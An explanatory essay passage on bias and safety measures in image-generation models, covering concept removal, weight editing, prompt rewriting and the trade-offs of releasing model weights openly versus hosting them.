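When a model draws nearly every surgeon as a white man, removing a concept cannot fix the skew, because users need the model to draw surgeons, men and white people. Filters cannot catch the skew either, so layering these defences does not reduce it.

UCE can still help by adjusting what the model produces for "surgeon" instead of replacing it. The edit changes the model's weights, so it also works in downloaded copies. It is easy to undo, but that matters much less here because most users have no reason to undo it. A hosted service can instead reword prompts, though a general push for variety can fail, as it did with Gemini's German soldiers.

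### The dispute over releasing weights

Much of the research on concept removal depended on open weights. Lu and colleagues could not have compared seven removal methods through a company's website, and Shi and colleagues could not have changed the activations inside a hosted model. Supporters of open release can reasonably argue that without it the public would have to trust what developers report in their own cards.

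Users also benefit because they can run a model on their own computers without sending private pictures to a company, and can keep using it if the company changes its prices or rules. People with dwarfism could fine-tune a model to portray them accurately without waiting for a large developer to do it.

The argument against open release is that the freedom to modify a model also lets users remove its safeguards and share the result, and developers cannot recall the copies. The victims, including children shown in abuse images that offenders have used to fine-tune models, get none of the benefits of open release.

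The harm added by releasing another model for download depends on what people can already download. A model no better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 would give an abuser little new. One that makes convincing edits from a single photograph could give him much more, and results for newer generators in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* suggest that better models also follow harmful requests more reliably. Hosting a model does not make it safe, as supporters of open release can point out, since Grok was hosted and produced millions of sexualised pictures. But X greatly reduced the number within days by restricting access, which nobody could have done with downloaded copies.

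The two sides also disagree about whether imperfect safeguards are worth building in. Removing concepts before release would protect people who use the unmodified model, but given the results of the recovery tests, developers could not rely on it to stop determined abusers.

A developer could give outside researchers access to a model's weights without publishing them. That would preserve much of the research benefit and reduce the risk of misuse, but ordinary users would gain nothing. The developer would also choose who could examine the model, and might turn away the researchers most likely to find serious faults.
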